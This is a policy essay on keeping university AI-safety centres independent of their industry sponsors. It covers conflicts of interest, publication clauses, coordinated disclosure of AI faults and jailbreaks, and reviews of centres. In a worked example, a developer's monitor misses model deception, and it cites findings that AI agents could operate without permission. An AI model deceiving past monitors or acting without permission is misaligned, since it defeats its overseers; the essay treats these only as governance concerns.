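Dual affiliation means holding a university post and a company post at the same time. In 2018, when Facebook was hiring professors on these terms, Ben Recht, David Forsyth and Alexei Efros argued in an essay called *You Cannot Serve Two Masters* that the arrangement harms universities. A professor who gives most of her week to a company has less time for students and for running her department, and her two employers may want different things from her.

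Defenders, including Yann LeCun, who held posts at both Facebook and New York University, reply that many of these professors would otherwise leave universities altogether. A professor with two posts can keep teaching, and her students may get data, computing power and advice that the university could not provide.

Later events give each side some support. LeCun kept his university post throughout his twelve years at the company. Marco Pavone is a Stanford professor and a distinguished research scientist at Nvidia, and the center's course list shows him co-teaching a robotics class. So a professor can hold a company post and still teach, although two examples can't show how common this is, or whether either man would otherwise have left academia. But universities are losing more and more young academics, which suggests that dual affiliation hasn't stopped the departures its defenders wanted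 to prevent. There seems to be no good study comparing the students of dual-affiliated professors with those of their colleagues.

Professors at a safety research centre who also work for an AI company might speak less freely about the dangers of AI, even if the company never asks them to keep quiet. Geoffrey Hinton divided his time between Google and the University of Toronto for about ten years. He left Google in 2023, saying he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. He added that Google had acted responsibly, so he seems to have held back by his own choice.

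The Stanford Center for AI Safety's published affiliations show the range of ties a centre has to consider. Of its 16 faculty affiliates, Pavone is the only one listed with a current research post at an outside company. Mirhoseini has founded a company, Nina Vasan has advised Pinterest and TikTok, and Somil Bansal has worked with companies including Google and Boeing. These ties are not evidence of bias in anyone's research. The entries omit how people divide their time, whether they own shares and which studies they stay out of, which would be more useful to a reader than company names.

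A safety centre could reasonably accept dual-affiliated professors as teachers and collaborators, provided they do not choose, lead or review studies of their own company or its direct competitors. It would do better to allow its core staff a day a week of consulting for companies the centre does not study, or unpaid leave of up to two years. A professor on leave openly works for one employer at a time.

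### Disclosure, share bans and recusal

Disclosure is the easiest rule to introduce. MIT's (2017) policy on conflicts of interest in research advises researchers "when in doubt-disclose". It also totals everything a researcher receives from one company, including pay, sponsored travel and shares, so she can't make a large financial tie look small by splitting it up. But a job she is only discussing might not count, because the total covers what she has already received. A centre's policy should explicitly mention discussions about future jobs.

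Disclosure can also backfire. In a 2005 experiment, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people advise others on the value of a jar of coins. Some advisers earned more if the other person guessed too high. When they had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated even more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough. Disclosure is therefore most useful if it goes to someone who can reassign the work.

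Banning researchers from holding shares in AI companies removes the conflict of interest itself. A ban became more urgent in November, when Anthropic's shares began trading and any researcher could buy them through an ordinary broker. It should cover options, promised shares and a spouse's holdings, with an exception for broad index funds. The ban works badly for recruits from the companies, who often own shares they can't yet sell. The centre would lose valuable knowledge if it refused to hire them, so it should instead keep them off the relevant studies until they have sold. This should apply even to a researcher who has pledged all her shares to charity, because she still has some reason to want the price to rise.

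Recusal means that someone with a conflict stays out of a decision. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) requires it of anyone with a financial interest in the company under evaluation. A centre should also require it of anyone with a financial interest in a competitor, because someone who owns Anthropic shares could gain from a report that damages OpenAI. Apollo Research also refuses work if its payment depends on the outcome, and a centre should likewise not tie individual bonuses to the outcome.

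Recusal fails when nobody else can do the job. In a group of 35, perhaps two people understand a particular method, and if one of them is married to an employee of the company, the other has nobody to check her work. Centres could agree in advance to lend each other reviewers for such cases. METR also discloses, in the assessment itself, any conflicts it could not resolve.

### Waiting periods, rotation and return posts

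American law bars senior bank examiners from working for a bank they examined until a year after they leave the regulator. An AI safety centre may not be able to copy this rule. OpenAI, Anthropic and METR are all in California, where the law voids most agreements that stop people from changing jobs. A promise by a developer not to hire the centre's staff could also breach competition law, so the centre would need legal advice before asking for one.

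A centre can instead pay researchers to stay. It might offer a bonus for completing six months back at the centre after a company placement, although some researchers will still prefer the company's offer. Another approach comes from auditing, where an American accounting firm may not audit a listed company if the company's finance chief worked on its audit for that firm in the past year. The rule restricts the firm and leaves the employee free to move. Similarly, a centre could announce when a researcher joins a company she has studied and have someone else recheck her last year of work on that company.

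Rotation limits how close a researcher gets to one company, but a series of short placements can leave her with no finished project and several potential employers to please. Companies also offer residencies. According to cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), the Anthropic Residency gives established technical leaders a paid research placement of six weeks to six months. A professor could learn a lot there, but when she returns, the centre should treat her as a former Anthropic employee and keep her off studies of the company for a while.

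A guaranteed return post makes it easier for researchers on placement to turn down a company's offer. Tenured professors on leave already have one, but postdocs usually don't, and their contracts may end during the placement. Keeping a postdoc for another year would cost about $100,000, including benefits. The centre should set this money aside before the placement begins, because a promise that depends on next year's fundraising will not reassure postdocs. It should also specify what the postdoc will work on afterwards, or they could return without a project.

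### Credit for work that cannot be published

Promotion committees can credit confidential work if people they trust are allowed to read it. Two senior scientists from outside the centre could sign the company's confidentiality terms, read the full report and write to the committee about its quality without revealing the contents. The company may not want more people to see its secrets, so the centre should name these readers in the original agreement.

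Software and replications are easier to judge because anyone can examine them. Many universities have signed the San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment, which recommends valuing datasets and software as well as papers. A committee could ask whether other groups rely on a researcher's software. It could also count a careful replication as a full paper, even if it confirms the original result.

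New tenure criteria may make little difference at first, because the letters that matter most come from outside professors, many of whom will keep counting papers. So a junior researcher on a placement should have a day or two each week for work she can publish regardless of what the company redacts.

### A job offer in the middle of a placement

Suppose a university pays a postdoc $75,000 a year and places her at an AI developer for 2027 to study whether a training method makes the company's models deceptive. In July a manager there asks whether she would like to stay, and by August they are discussing a salary of $350,000 plus shares. In September she discovers that the company's monitoring system misses a common form of deception, and that managers relied on this system when they approved a recent release.

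The table shows how a sensible set of rules would deal with this.

| When | What the researcher must do | Who decides what happens next |
|---|---|---|
| July, within three working days of the manager's question | Tell the university's conflict of interest officer | The officer decides whether she can continue the talks and on what terms |
| August, if the talks continue | Stop making final judgements about the company | The officer appoints a colleague to make them |
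| September, on the day she finds the fault | Record the facts, preserve the evidence and report the fault to the centre | The colleague and an outside reviewer judge how serious it is |
| After the centre finishes its report | Tell the officer if she accepts the job | She decides whether to take it, and the centre rechecks her work |

An embedded researcher's duty to disclose begins when a manager at the company asks her about a job, before there is an offer. US law similarly bars federal employees from official matters that affect a company with which they are negotiating for a job. The company should also have to tell the centre when one of its managers approaches an embedded researcher, so that the centre doesn't rely solely on her disclosure.

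MIT's policy lets the conflict of interest officer handle ordinary cases and assigns complex ones to senior people, such as the head of the researcher's centre or the dean of her school. The dean would be the better choice here, because the head of the centre needs the company's cooperation for next year's placements and may have a stronger reason than the postdoc to play down the fault.

Recusal must not stop her from reporting what she found. Otherwise a company could silence an embedded researcher just by offering her a job. She should give her colleague the logs, explain how she found the problem and answer questions as a witness. The colleague then repeats the analysis and decides how serious the fault is. That way, the centre doesn't need to guess whether the postdoc is understating the fault to please her future employer or exaggerating it to prove that she is still independent.

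If she had hidden the talks until September, the centre would still need her evidence. It should investigate the fault first, at the same speed, and let the dean deal with the late disclosure separately. Her colleague would have to recheck everything she had concluded about the company since July, including any reassuring results, because a wish to please the company would most likely show in those.

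The officer should ask her to pause the job talks once she has found the fault, and the company should agree to keep any offer open until the report is finished. If she then delays the new job for six months to take up her return post, she will lose about $137,500 in salary, not counting the shares. The centre could offer a bonus to cover part of the loss, but it can't make her stay. If she leaves at once, the published report should mention her new job and say who checked her findings.

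## Protecting publication and handling dangerous findings

A centre can confirm a serious fault in a company's model and still be unable to publish the finding if its host signed a contract that restricts publication. The centre also needs a plan for findings it shouldn't publish at once, because people can use a report on a fault to exploit it.

### The clauses that decide what appears

Pre-publication review lets a sponsor read a paper before it appears. If the sponsor can only comment, the review does little harm and often catches mistakes. It becomes dangerous when it includes the further powers that lawyers tend to attach.

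A developer may have the power to delete confidential material before publication. Its lawyers may define this as everything a researcher learns on the premises, which would cover most of her results. A better contract lists what counts as confidential, such as model weights, architecture and customer data, and states that evidence of a model's dangerous behaviour is never confidential in itself.

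If a sponsor can delay a paper, the delay needs a maximum length. That period should start when the sponsor receives the first draft, and a revised draft should not restart it. Otherwise the sponsor could postpone the paper indefinitely by asking for small changes.

A non-disparagement clause is a promise not to criticise a company. It can silence a researcher even if their paper contains no secrets, because an accurate account of a dangerous model will make its developer look bad. In 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had made departing employees choose between signing such a promise and risking shares they had already earned. OpenAI soon dropped the practice. A centre should refuse these clauses and ask recruits from AI companies whether they have signed one.

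### The National Science Foundation's standard terms

The National Science Foundation (NSF) requires its consortia to use a standard contract, the *Membership Agreement*, and does not negotiate the wording. The universities keep the right to publish, but members can read each paper first and request a delay if they justify it in writing. The contract does not let members delete passages, and it has no non-disparagement clause.

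It leaves blanks for the maximum delay and for the time members have to request one. Under NSF's *I/UCRC Sample Agreement* of 2008, a company had 60 days to ask for a delay of up to a year, which could be longer than an AI model stays on the market. *Industry University Cooperative Research Centers (IUCRC) Program* (Reed, 2020) described 90 days as typical. That matches an older clause in NCURA's *Patent Clauses in Industrial Research Agreements*, which allows 30 days for review and another 60 for filing a patent.

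The 2008 version allowed delays only "for proprietary reasons". The current version does not specify who decides on requests, and it does not limit the reasons for them, so a member could ask for a delay because a result would embarrass it. A centre can settle both points in its bylaws, but the members' board has to approve the bylaws, so the centre should do this before any member is worried about a particular paper.

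The universities own the inventions, and members get a royalty-free, non-exclusive licence if they pay the patent costs. The 2008 sample also let a company obtain an exclusive licence if no other member wanted one. The current agreement omits this option, and a safety centre's agreement should too, because a developer with exclusive rights to a better way of detecting deception could stop its rivals from using it.

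Patents are a legitimate reason to delay publication briefly, because most countries refuse to patent an invention that the inventor has already published. But a university can file a provisional US patent application within days, so 60 days is plenty.

Members can normally use a centre's software for free and sell improved versions if they pay the centre a royalty. A centre can instead release all its software under the Apache open-source licence and seek no patents on it. Open release suits safety research better because other scientists need to run the same tests.

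These terms are a fair baseline for a consortium that studies shared problems. A developer that lends an unreleased model has more to protect, so it will reasonably want a narrow power to delete material from papers. A university that also accepts an unlimited delay gives up a right that NSF's consortia can normally keep.

### The 2020 election study

A study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election shows how much can go wrong even with good publication terms. Meta, which owns both platforms, paid for the study and worked on it with 17 outside academics, who took no money from the company. Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academics and chose the other 15.

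*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta's staff helped design the studies and handled the raw data, but that the lead academics had the final say on the analysis plans and the text, and that Meta could not block any results. The team registered its plans before the data were available, so readers could check whether it had dropped an unwelcome test. Other researchers can apply to a University of Michigan archive for data with users' identities removed.

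In that paper's experiment, 23,377 people agreed to let the researchers study their Facebook use, and Facebook showed about half of them less content from politically like-minded sources. Over three months, such content made up 36.2 per cent of what this group saw, compared with 53.7 per cent for the other participants. The change had no measurable effect on eight measures of political attitudes. The researchers warned that the experiment could not capture the effects of years of Facebook use.

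Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, was the independent rapporteur for Meta's 2020 US election research partnership. He watched more than 500 hours of meetings and carried out 41 interviews. He told Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, that the research was trustworthy but the partnership was not a model for others. Wagner concluded that the academics had "independence by permission".

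Meta could refuse requests on privacy or legal grounds, and it did not let the academics invent new features to test. They could inspect code and watch Meta's researchers run analyses on a shared screen, but they never had raw data on individual users. One team asked for data on who follows whom and was refused. After a journal accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher said the team could have used network data after all. Wagner could not tell whether the refusal was evasion or a misunderstanding. Former employees told him that Meta's researchers would answer questions truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything.

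Meta also influenced which papers came first. It recommended starting with the experiments, which its researchers expected to show the smallest effects. The experiments were also the quickest to analyse, so the recommendation doesn't prove manipulation, but the early headlines were favourable to Facebook.

The academics controlled the wording of the papers but not Meta's publicity. Meta's head of global affairs wrote in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (Clegg, 2023) that the experiments added to research showing "little evidence" that its platforms alone cause harmful polarisation. Wagner thought some of his claims went beyond the findings. Clegg also wrote that the academics had full independence throughout and that Meta had no authority to restrict what they found. Meta had wanted to release his statement before the papers, but held it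 back when Stroud and Tucker objected. A contract could forbid early statements like this and give researchers a few days to prepare a reply.

### The dispute over Facebook's feed

Another paper from the project, by Andrew Guess and colleagues, compared Facebook's usual feed with one that showed the newest posts first. The share of untrustworthy content was 40.9 per cent lower in the usual feed. But Meta had made 63 emergency changes to that feed around the election, some to limit false claims of voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, objected that the paper had not reported these changes.

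Using other data from Meta, they found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24 per cent in a period that overlapped with the experiment. If the emergency changes caused the whole fall, and it was just as large for the people in the experiment, then without those changes the usual feed would have had only about 22 per cent less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. That difference is in the same direction as the experiment's result, but roughly half as large.

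This calculation is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and the periods do not match exactly. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) reports that Meta reversed some of the changes by early December, before the experiment ended. The public still does not know the dates or effects of most of the changes.

The researchers stood by their process and results, and pointed out that they had described the findings as more nuanced than Meta suggested. Their paper had also warned that a different ranking system might give different results. Meta said it had been transparent with the researchers about its actions, according to a Wall Street Journal report reposted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. The journal *Science* published an editorial to alert readers to the problem, but its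 editor said no correction was warranted.

A year later, two of the academics on the project, González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), agreed in *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work* that companies have too much power over data, but denied that Meta had controlled how the team coded its variables. Their critics answered in *Reply to González-Bailón et al* that the academics had relied on Meta's classification methods and that none of the original papers had explicitly mentioned the emergency changes. Nyhan and colleagues did rely on a Facebook tool to estimate users' politics, though they disclosed this and published checks on the tool's accuracy.

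If Meta told the academics about the changes, their paper should have listed them, and if it didn't, the contract should have required Meta to tell them. A centre can cover both cases by requiring the company to keep a dated log of every change to the system under study and reserving the right to publish that log. AI developers also change their models' hidden instructions and safety filters, sometimes without telling users. An update halfway through a study could make a model look safer than the version the researchers meant to test, even if nobody intended this.

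### Three reasons for withholding

A company might ask a centre to withhold part of a report because it reveals a trade secret, describes a fault the company hasn't fixed, or could help someone cause serious harm. The contract should treat these reasons separately, because different people have a motive to exaggerate each one and they stop applying at different times.

| Reason | Who decides first | Time limit | Appeal |
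|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secret | The company, within 30 days of receiving the draft | Two years, or less if the information becomes public | An outside panel |
| A fault not yet fixed | The centre's director | 90 days after the centre reports it, plus 30 if a repair is nearly ready | An outside panel |
| Knowledge that could help someone cause serious harm | Independent specialists in the subject | None, but a new review every six months | Different specialists, whom the outside panel appoints |

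The company knows best which details its rivals lack, so it can reasonably make the first decision about what counts as a trade secret. It should have to identify the passage it wants changed, explain the commercial harm and offer substitute wording. For example, it might replace the exact size of a training run with "one of the company's largest".

The company should not decide when to reveal a fault, because it could then delay disclosure by repairing the fault slowly. The centre's director could publish early if attackers were already using the fault and a warning would help people protect themselves.

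Decisions about dangerous findings are the hardest because the company might exaggerate a danger to bury an embarrassing result, and the researchers might play it down to get a paper. Independent specialists can also make mistakes. In December 2011 an American advisory board asked two journals to omit the methods from studies that had made bird flu spread between ferrets through the air. The board reviewed revised versions in March 2012 and supported publishing both, although several members still objected to one. Without the second review, the request to omit the methods might have stood for years.

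Even when the methods have to stay secret, the centre should publish that it found a danger, how serious it is and which models have it. A company that objects to publication should have to give all its reasons at once. Otherwise, if it failed to get a paragraph removed as a trade secret, it could try again by claiming that the same paragraph endangers the public.

### From discovery to public report

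*FLARE-AI* (2026) explains that computer security researchers have spent about three decades working out how to report faults safely. In coordinated disclosure, the researcher tells the software's maker privately and sets a date for publication. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University normally allows 45 days. Google's Project Zero allows 90, plus another 30 for users to install the repair if the maker finishes it within the first 90. The date generally stands even if the maker has done nothing, which gives the maker a reason to act quickly.

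AI researchers have no equally settled system. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) argues that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to tell companies about jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. Companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, so not reporting one usually wastes a chance to fix it.

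A fault in one model often exists in others too. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) therefore proposed a standard report and a coordination centre that would send it to everyone affected. FLARE-AI puts part of this into practice. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, its website turns a completed form into a standard report, which the user can send to developers, government agencies, incident databases or the Carnegie Mellon institute that runs CERT. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* describes FLARE-AI as a working demo, so a centre should also have a named contact at each company.

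A centre could follow these steps:

1. The researcher saves the logs, notes the exact version of the model and tells the centre the same day.
2. The centre alerts the company within a day if the danger is urgent. Otherwise a colleague repeats the test first.
3. The centre sends the company a standard report, which starts the 90 days.
4. It checks other models where it can, and tells their developers what to look for.
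5. It tells a government body, such as the UK's AI Security Institute or the American centre at NIST, about any fault that could cause serious harm.
6. The company repairs the fault, and the centre tests the repair.
7. The company reviews a draft of the public report for 30 days, within the original 90.
8. The centre publishes the report, with a list of what it withheld and why.

Telling other developers about a dangerous behaviour found in one company's model could breach the centre's confidentiality agreement with that company. The agreement should let the centre describe the behaviour and how to test for it, without revealing how the company's model works. The centre should tell all the other developers on the same day, so that none of them learns of a rival's weakness before the others.

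The company may have its own duty to tell the government. California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they pose an imminent danger of death or serious injury. But a fault that researchers find in a test may not count as an incident, so the centre shouldn't assume officials already know.

Some AI faults will take longer than 90 days to repair. A filter can block a jailbreak quickly, but a tendency to deceive may come from months of training. Delaying publication by another year would leave customers relying on a model that the centre knows is unsafe. The centre can instead publish on time and leave out only the instructions for triggering the fault.

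### Whistleblower protection

Legal protection for people who report dangers at AI companies has improved, but it is poorly suited to embedded researchers. Since January 2026, California has barred frontier developers from punishing employees who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. The law covers employees whose job is to deal with critical safety risks. A university employee probably does not qualify, even if she works alongside developer employees who do.

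European law is broader. Since August 2026 the European Union's whistleblower rules have applied to breaches of its AI Act, and they cover contractors and trainees as well as employees. In the United States, a 2016 law protects anyone who reveals a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected breach of the law. Both protections concern lawbreaking, but a model can be very dangerous even if its developer has broken no law.

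Anthropic's stock market listing may give researchers slightly more protection. American law protects employees of listed companies, and of their contractors, who report suspected fraud against shareholders. A researcher who believed that Anthropic had misled investors about safety might be able to rely on this, but she would need legal advice first.

The contract should fill the gaps, and in it the company could promise not to sue a researcher, end her access or complain to her employer because of an honest report to a regulator. This promise would cover whom she tells about a fault, while the legal protection for testing discussed earlier covers how she finds it. The university should make a similar promise, because a centre that fears losing a sponsor might suppress a finding itself. A doctoral student would then need someone outside the centre to tell, such as the university's research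 integrity officer.

### A dispute with dates

The postdoc in the earlier example discovers in September 2027 that a developer's monitoring system misses a common form of deception, and that managers relied on this system when they approved a release. The centre wants to publish both findings, but the developer does not.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 7 September 2027 | The postdoc saves the evidence and tells the centre |
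| 8 September | The centre tells the company's head of safety, and the 90 days begin |
| 15 September | The danger remains, so the postdoc tells the board's safety committee |
| 22 September | A colleague confirms the fault, and the centre tells other developers and the government what to look for |
| 20 October | The centre sends the company its draft report |
| 19 November | The company asks for a year's delay and three deletions |
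| 22 November | The centre accepts one deletion and refuses the other requests |
| 23 November | The company appeals to the outside panel |
| 3 December | The panel decides |
| 7 December | The centre publishes its report |
| 6 January 2028 | The centre publishes the examples it had held back |

The company wants to delete a description of how the monitor works, some examples of deception that the monitor misses, and the sentence about the managers. The centre agrees to delete the description as a trade secret, because readers can understand the fault without it. The other two requests go to the panel.

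The company shows the panel that it is already testing a repair, so the panel lets it keep the examples out of the report for another 30 days. After that, the centre will publish them even if the repair has failed. The panel keeps the sentence about the managers because it reveals no secret and helps nobody attack the system. It refuses the year-long delay because the contract does not allow one.

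The panel should have three members. Each side would choose one when it signed the contract, and those two would choose the third, perhaps a retired judge. Both sides would pay into a fund at the start, so that the centre could afford to defend its report. If each member worked for three days at $3,000 a day, a case would cost $27,000.

The panel would rule on one passage at a time and could never block the whole report. The company would have to prove its case for redacting each passage. The panel could also restore redacted text, which METR can't do by disputing Anthropic's redactions in public.

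A company might worry that a mistaken ruling would expose a secret, which could not be undone. That is a good reason to leave a disputed passage out while the panel considers it. But the panel should have ten days to rule, and the rest of the report should appear on time even if the panel misses that deadline. The disputed passage could then stay out for two more weeks, after which the centre would be free to publish it. Without these deadlines, a company could block the passage by choosing a panel member who was never available to meet.

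The contract should make the panel's ruling final and bar the company from asking a court to block anything the panel has cleared. The company could still end the partnership after the usual notice, but by then the report would be public.

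## Checking independence and reviewing or closing the centre

A centre with an excellent contract can still be timid, so judging its independence requires looking at its conduct as well as its documents. Six checks cover the four questions: who sets the agenda, who controls access, who can delay publication and what happens if a sponsor leaves. A journalist or prospective donor could make all six checks, though each can give a misleading result.

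### Six checks

The best sign that a centre sets its own agenda is that it has carried out a project a sponsor opposed. This check misses projects that nobody proposed for fear of an objection. It would also be easy to game, because a friendly sponsor could object to a harmless project to make the centre look independent. A centre should therefore publish every objection with the sponsor's reasons, so that readers can judge whether the project threatened the sponsor's interests.

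An outsider can also check whether a company has cut off a centre's access after the centre criticised it. Uninterrupted access means little unless the centre has published something its sponsors disliked, because it may never have criticised them. A company can also punish a centre quietly by answering its requests slowly or offering only older models. A yearly log of what the centre requested, what it received and how long it waited would reveal this.

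Published contracts show what a sponsor may delete or delay, but not what the two sides agreed by email. A centre could also publish a general agreement with no restrictions and put the restrictions in a separate, unpublished agreement for each project. Unfavourable results are better evidence, because they show that the centre has used its publication rights at least once. But a centre could easily produce such results by criticising companies that don't fund it, or by reporting small faults that its sponsors have already fixed. It helps to compare how often its papers criticise sponsors with how often they criticise other companies.

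The time from result to publication can reveal delays that aren't written into any contract. It should be measured from when a researcher first saves the evidence, since a centre could otherwise call a result "preliminary" until its sponsor was ready. Even then, the average time excludes results that are never published, and a short delay may only mean that nobody checked the work properly.

A centre's accounts can show whether it could operate without its largest sponsor, if they count compute and seconded staff as well as cash. But its researchers may also need access to the sponsor's unreleased models, which the accounts don't measure and other funding couldn't replace. A centre could also make itself look less dependent on one sponsor than it is by listing a company, its foundation and its subsidiary separately.

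### Five organisations compared

The table applies the checks to the Center on Responsible AI and Governance (CRAIG), the Stanford Center for AI Safety, Binghamton's new centre, METR and the Health Effects Institute. "Not disclosed" means the answer is not in the organisation's main documents about its sponsors and research, though it may be public elsewhere.

| Check | CRAIG | Stanford | Binghamton | METR | Health Effects Institute |
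|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts published | Standard membership agreement is public; bylaws not disclosed | Prices and benefits are public; contracts not disclosed | Not disclosed | Main terms are public; full contracts not disclosed | Firewall rules are public; sponsors' contracts not disclosed |
| Projects pursued against a sponsor's wishes | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
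| Unfavourable results published | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Yes: AI agents inside four companies could plausibly start operating without permission | Yes: a 2010 review found strong evidence that traffic pollution worsens children's asthma |
| Access lost after criticism | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | No special access to lose | None reported, but companies could leave its 2026 pilot in silence | Not disclosed |
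| Time from result to publication | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | About two months for the 2026 pilot | Not disclosed for each study, but a yearly list shows which reports are under review |
| Ability to operate without the largest sponsor | Would lose its federal money for administration; reserves not disclosed | Sponsors are public; amounts not disclosed | Doubtful, since one group of donors gave $30 million; reserves not disclosed | Could still test other companies' models; funding shares not disclosed | Could lose any one carmaker, but losing the EPA would be much harder |

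None of the five discloses a project it carried out against a sponsor's wishes. This is the easiest gap to fill, because publishing a list of sponsors' objections would take almost no resources.

Readers can't use the table to rank the organisations, because the organisations do different work and some are very new. Binghamton University's *New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* is mostly a statement of aims, which is reasonable while the centre is still being set up. The centre's blank cells in the table would be more worrying if they were still blank in two years.

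CRAIG may have too few members. It lists 11 industry members, while the 2020 federal rules require a centre with four universities to have at least 12 full memberships. A government agency could make up the difference without appearing on a list of industry members. If none does, losing even one company would harm CRAIG more than the loss of the fee alone.

METR's entries are less flattering because it disclosed that it had set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions, partly to protect its relationships with the companies. A reader commented under METR's summary that METR needs these relationships more than the companies need its evaluations. That is probably true, but it may be equally true of centres that have made no such disclosure.

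### What evaluations of older centres found

American evaluators have studied cooperative research centres since the 1980s. They mainly wanted to know whether the centres lasted and whether companies benefited.

*Research Center Sustainability and Survival* (Gray, Tornatzky and colleagues, 2012) reported that about two thirds of the centres launched over thirty years were still operating. It also examined four that had failed, for reasons that included poor planning for the end of federal money, directors who left without a good successor, and universities that withdrew their support. Angry sponsors were not among the causes it listed, which fits what happened at Oxford, where the university closed an institute that funders still wanted to support. But the sponsors of cooperative research centres are members who choose the projects, so they seldom have much reason to be angry.

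When a centre survives, it can also be easy to miss that its purpose has changed. Villanova University revived a declining communications centre by moving it towards contract research, and Gray and his colleagues present this as a success. It may well have been one for Villanova, but a safety centre that did the same would let its customers choose more of its research questions.

The National Science Foundation also supports Engineering Research Centers, usually for about ten years. *Post-Graduation Status of National Science Foundation Engineering Research Centers* surveyed 33 of them after their federal funding ended. The ERC Association's *Major Impacts on Academic Engineering* reports that 82 per cent of centres had survived largely intact in 2010. One centre lost its federal funding after failing a review in 2006, shrank from three universities to one, and was still doing well in 2018.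 However, the ERC Association's *Life After NSF* reports that most survivors had less money and fewer professors, students and company sponsors. The association's *Graduation and Sustainability Strategies* warns that many or most of a centre's education programmes will probably end unless the university and companies keep paying for them.

A company's membership is usually shorter than the life of a centre. *Metrics from the IUCRC Evaluation Project* (McGowen, 2017) found that about 80 per cent of members intended to renew, but that members stayed for only 3.8 years on average. A centre with 12 members should therefore expect to lose about three a year, whatever it publishes. If a company leaves after the centre publishes a critical paper, an outsider can't assume that the paper was the reason.

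Members were more likely to want to renew if they found the research relevant. In 2015–16 they considered about 41 per cent of their centres' projects irrelevant to their own needs. In a safety centre, a figure like this could be a good sign, because it would suggest that no member was getting everything it wanted, though it would be a weakness in a centre judged by its service to industry.

One company estimated that a centre's research on machine maintenance was saving it about half a billion dollars a year. But the evaluators had picked that centre as one of three mature, high-performing ones. Only about 40 per cent of members answered the regular survey, and McGowen notes that a tenth of participants get 80 per cent of the big benefits.

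Savings are also a poor measure of safety research. If a study led a developer to withdraw a dangerous model, the company would lose money, so the study would look like a failure.

The evidence on students is thinner. In *A Multivariate Study of Graduate Student Satisfaction and Other Outcomes*, Schneider called the supposed educational advantages of these centres mostly speculative. Lena Leonchuk has since found that participating students get better opportunities for career advancement, especially in business, according to Feedstuffs' *Study finds grad students benefit from industry/university collaborations*. Her study was a quasi-experiment, so it did not assign students to centres at random.

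The foundation treats it as a success when member companies hire a centre's students. At a safety centre, such hiring could be a warning sign, because the students may have been hoping for those jobs while they studied the companies' models.

Evaluators have paid less attention to whether sponsors hold back papers. The National Science Foundation asks centres to count their publications, presentations and theses, but does not require them to report papers that were delayed or never published. In a broader 1994 survey of American university-industry centres, by Wesley Cohen, Richard Florida and Richard Goe, about half of the centres let companies delay papers, and about a third let them delete information.

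These evaluations are therefore useful for keeping a centre open, but much less useful for judging whether its research is independent. They also did not measure whether any technology became safer.

### The independent evaluator

The National Science Foundation's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) keeps the requirement that an independent evaluator assess every cooperative research centre each year. According to NC State University's *Tasks & Timelines*, the evaluator attends the members' meetings twice a year, surveys members, professors and students, and reports to both the foundation and the centre's director. An evaluator who hears members discuss projects can notice things that don't appear in published documents.

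But the evaluator is not fully independent. NC State University, which coordinates the evaluations, encourages evaluators to become advisers to the director. Under the instructions in the university's *Center Evaluator Reports*, the evaluator asks the director to comment on a draft of the report, which is about five pages long, and the director then submits the report to the foundation. Since 2008 evaluators have also had to include a success story, though the instructions do not require a story about a failure. Since 2012 evaluators have also had to look for economic benefits.

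A safety centre could keep the role of evaluator but change its terms. A foundation or a learned society should appoint the evaluator, rather than the director, who depends on the sponsors, or the university, which may have its own reasons to dislike the centre. The evaluator should do no other work for the centre. Each year she would read the sponsors' objections, interview departing staff and students in private, and write a report that describes at least one case in which a sponsor's interests conflicted with the research. The director could have two weeks to point out factual errors, and the evaluator would then publish the report along with any corrections.

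### Fixed terms and outside review

Cooperative research centres have to apply again after their first five years. Reviewers consider the quality of the research, the opportunities for students and how much technology the centre has passed to its members. The centre must also have enough members over the whole period.

The National Science Foundation gives the example of a centre with two universities, which must average the equivalent of six full memberships a year, or 30 over five years. The centre meets this requirement if it has 6, 5, 6, 6 and 7, but falls one short if it has six in the last year instead of seven. A single company could therefore decide whether a centre meets the requirement, and the director would know this if that company asked her to reconsider a paper.

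Fixed terms are still useful because they force a decision on whether a centre deserves to continue. A safety centre should adopt them, but that decision should not depend on how many sponsors the centre has. Every five years, a few scientists who work elsewhere and take no money from the sponsors could read a random sample of its projects, including some it rejected or never published. At least one reviewer would need permission to read confidential material. The reviewers should consider whether other scientists could repeat the work and whether the centre avoided obvious questions about its sponsors.

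The reviewers should report at least 18 months before the term ends, so that staff have time to find other jobs if the centre has to close. AI can change a lot in five years, so a shorter review of the research agenda halfway through would also be sensible.

### Planning for closure

A centre should write its closure plan before it opens, while everyone still wants it to succeed. The foundation's rules for the end of an award mainly cover money and reports. The lead professor has 120 days to submit a final report and a public account of the results. The centre must also return any unspent membership fees to the foundation, so it can't save them to pay for its closure.

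People and secrets need rules as well:

| What the plan covers | What it should guarantee | Who takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Staff contracts | Six months' pay after notice of closure | The university |
| Doctoral students | Money and a supervisor until they finish | Their departments |
| Data and software | Public copies of everything the centre may release, within three months | A public archive |
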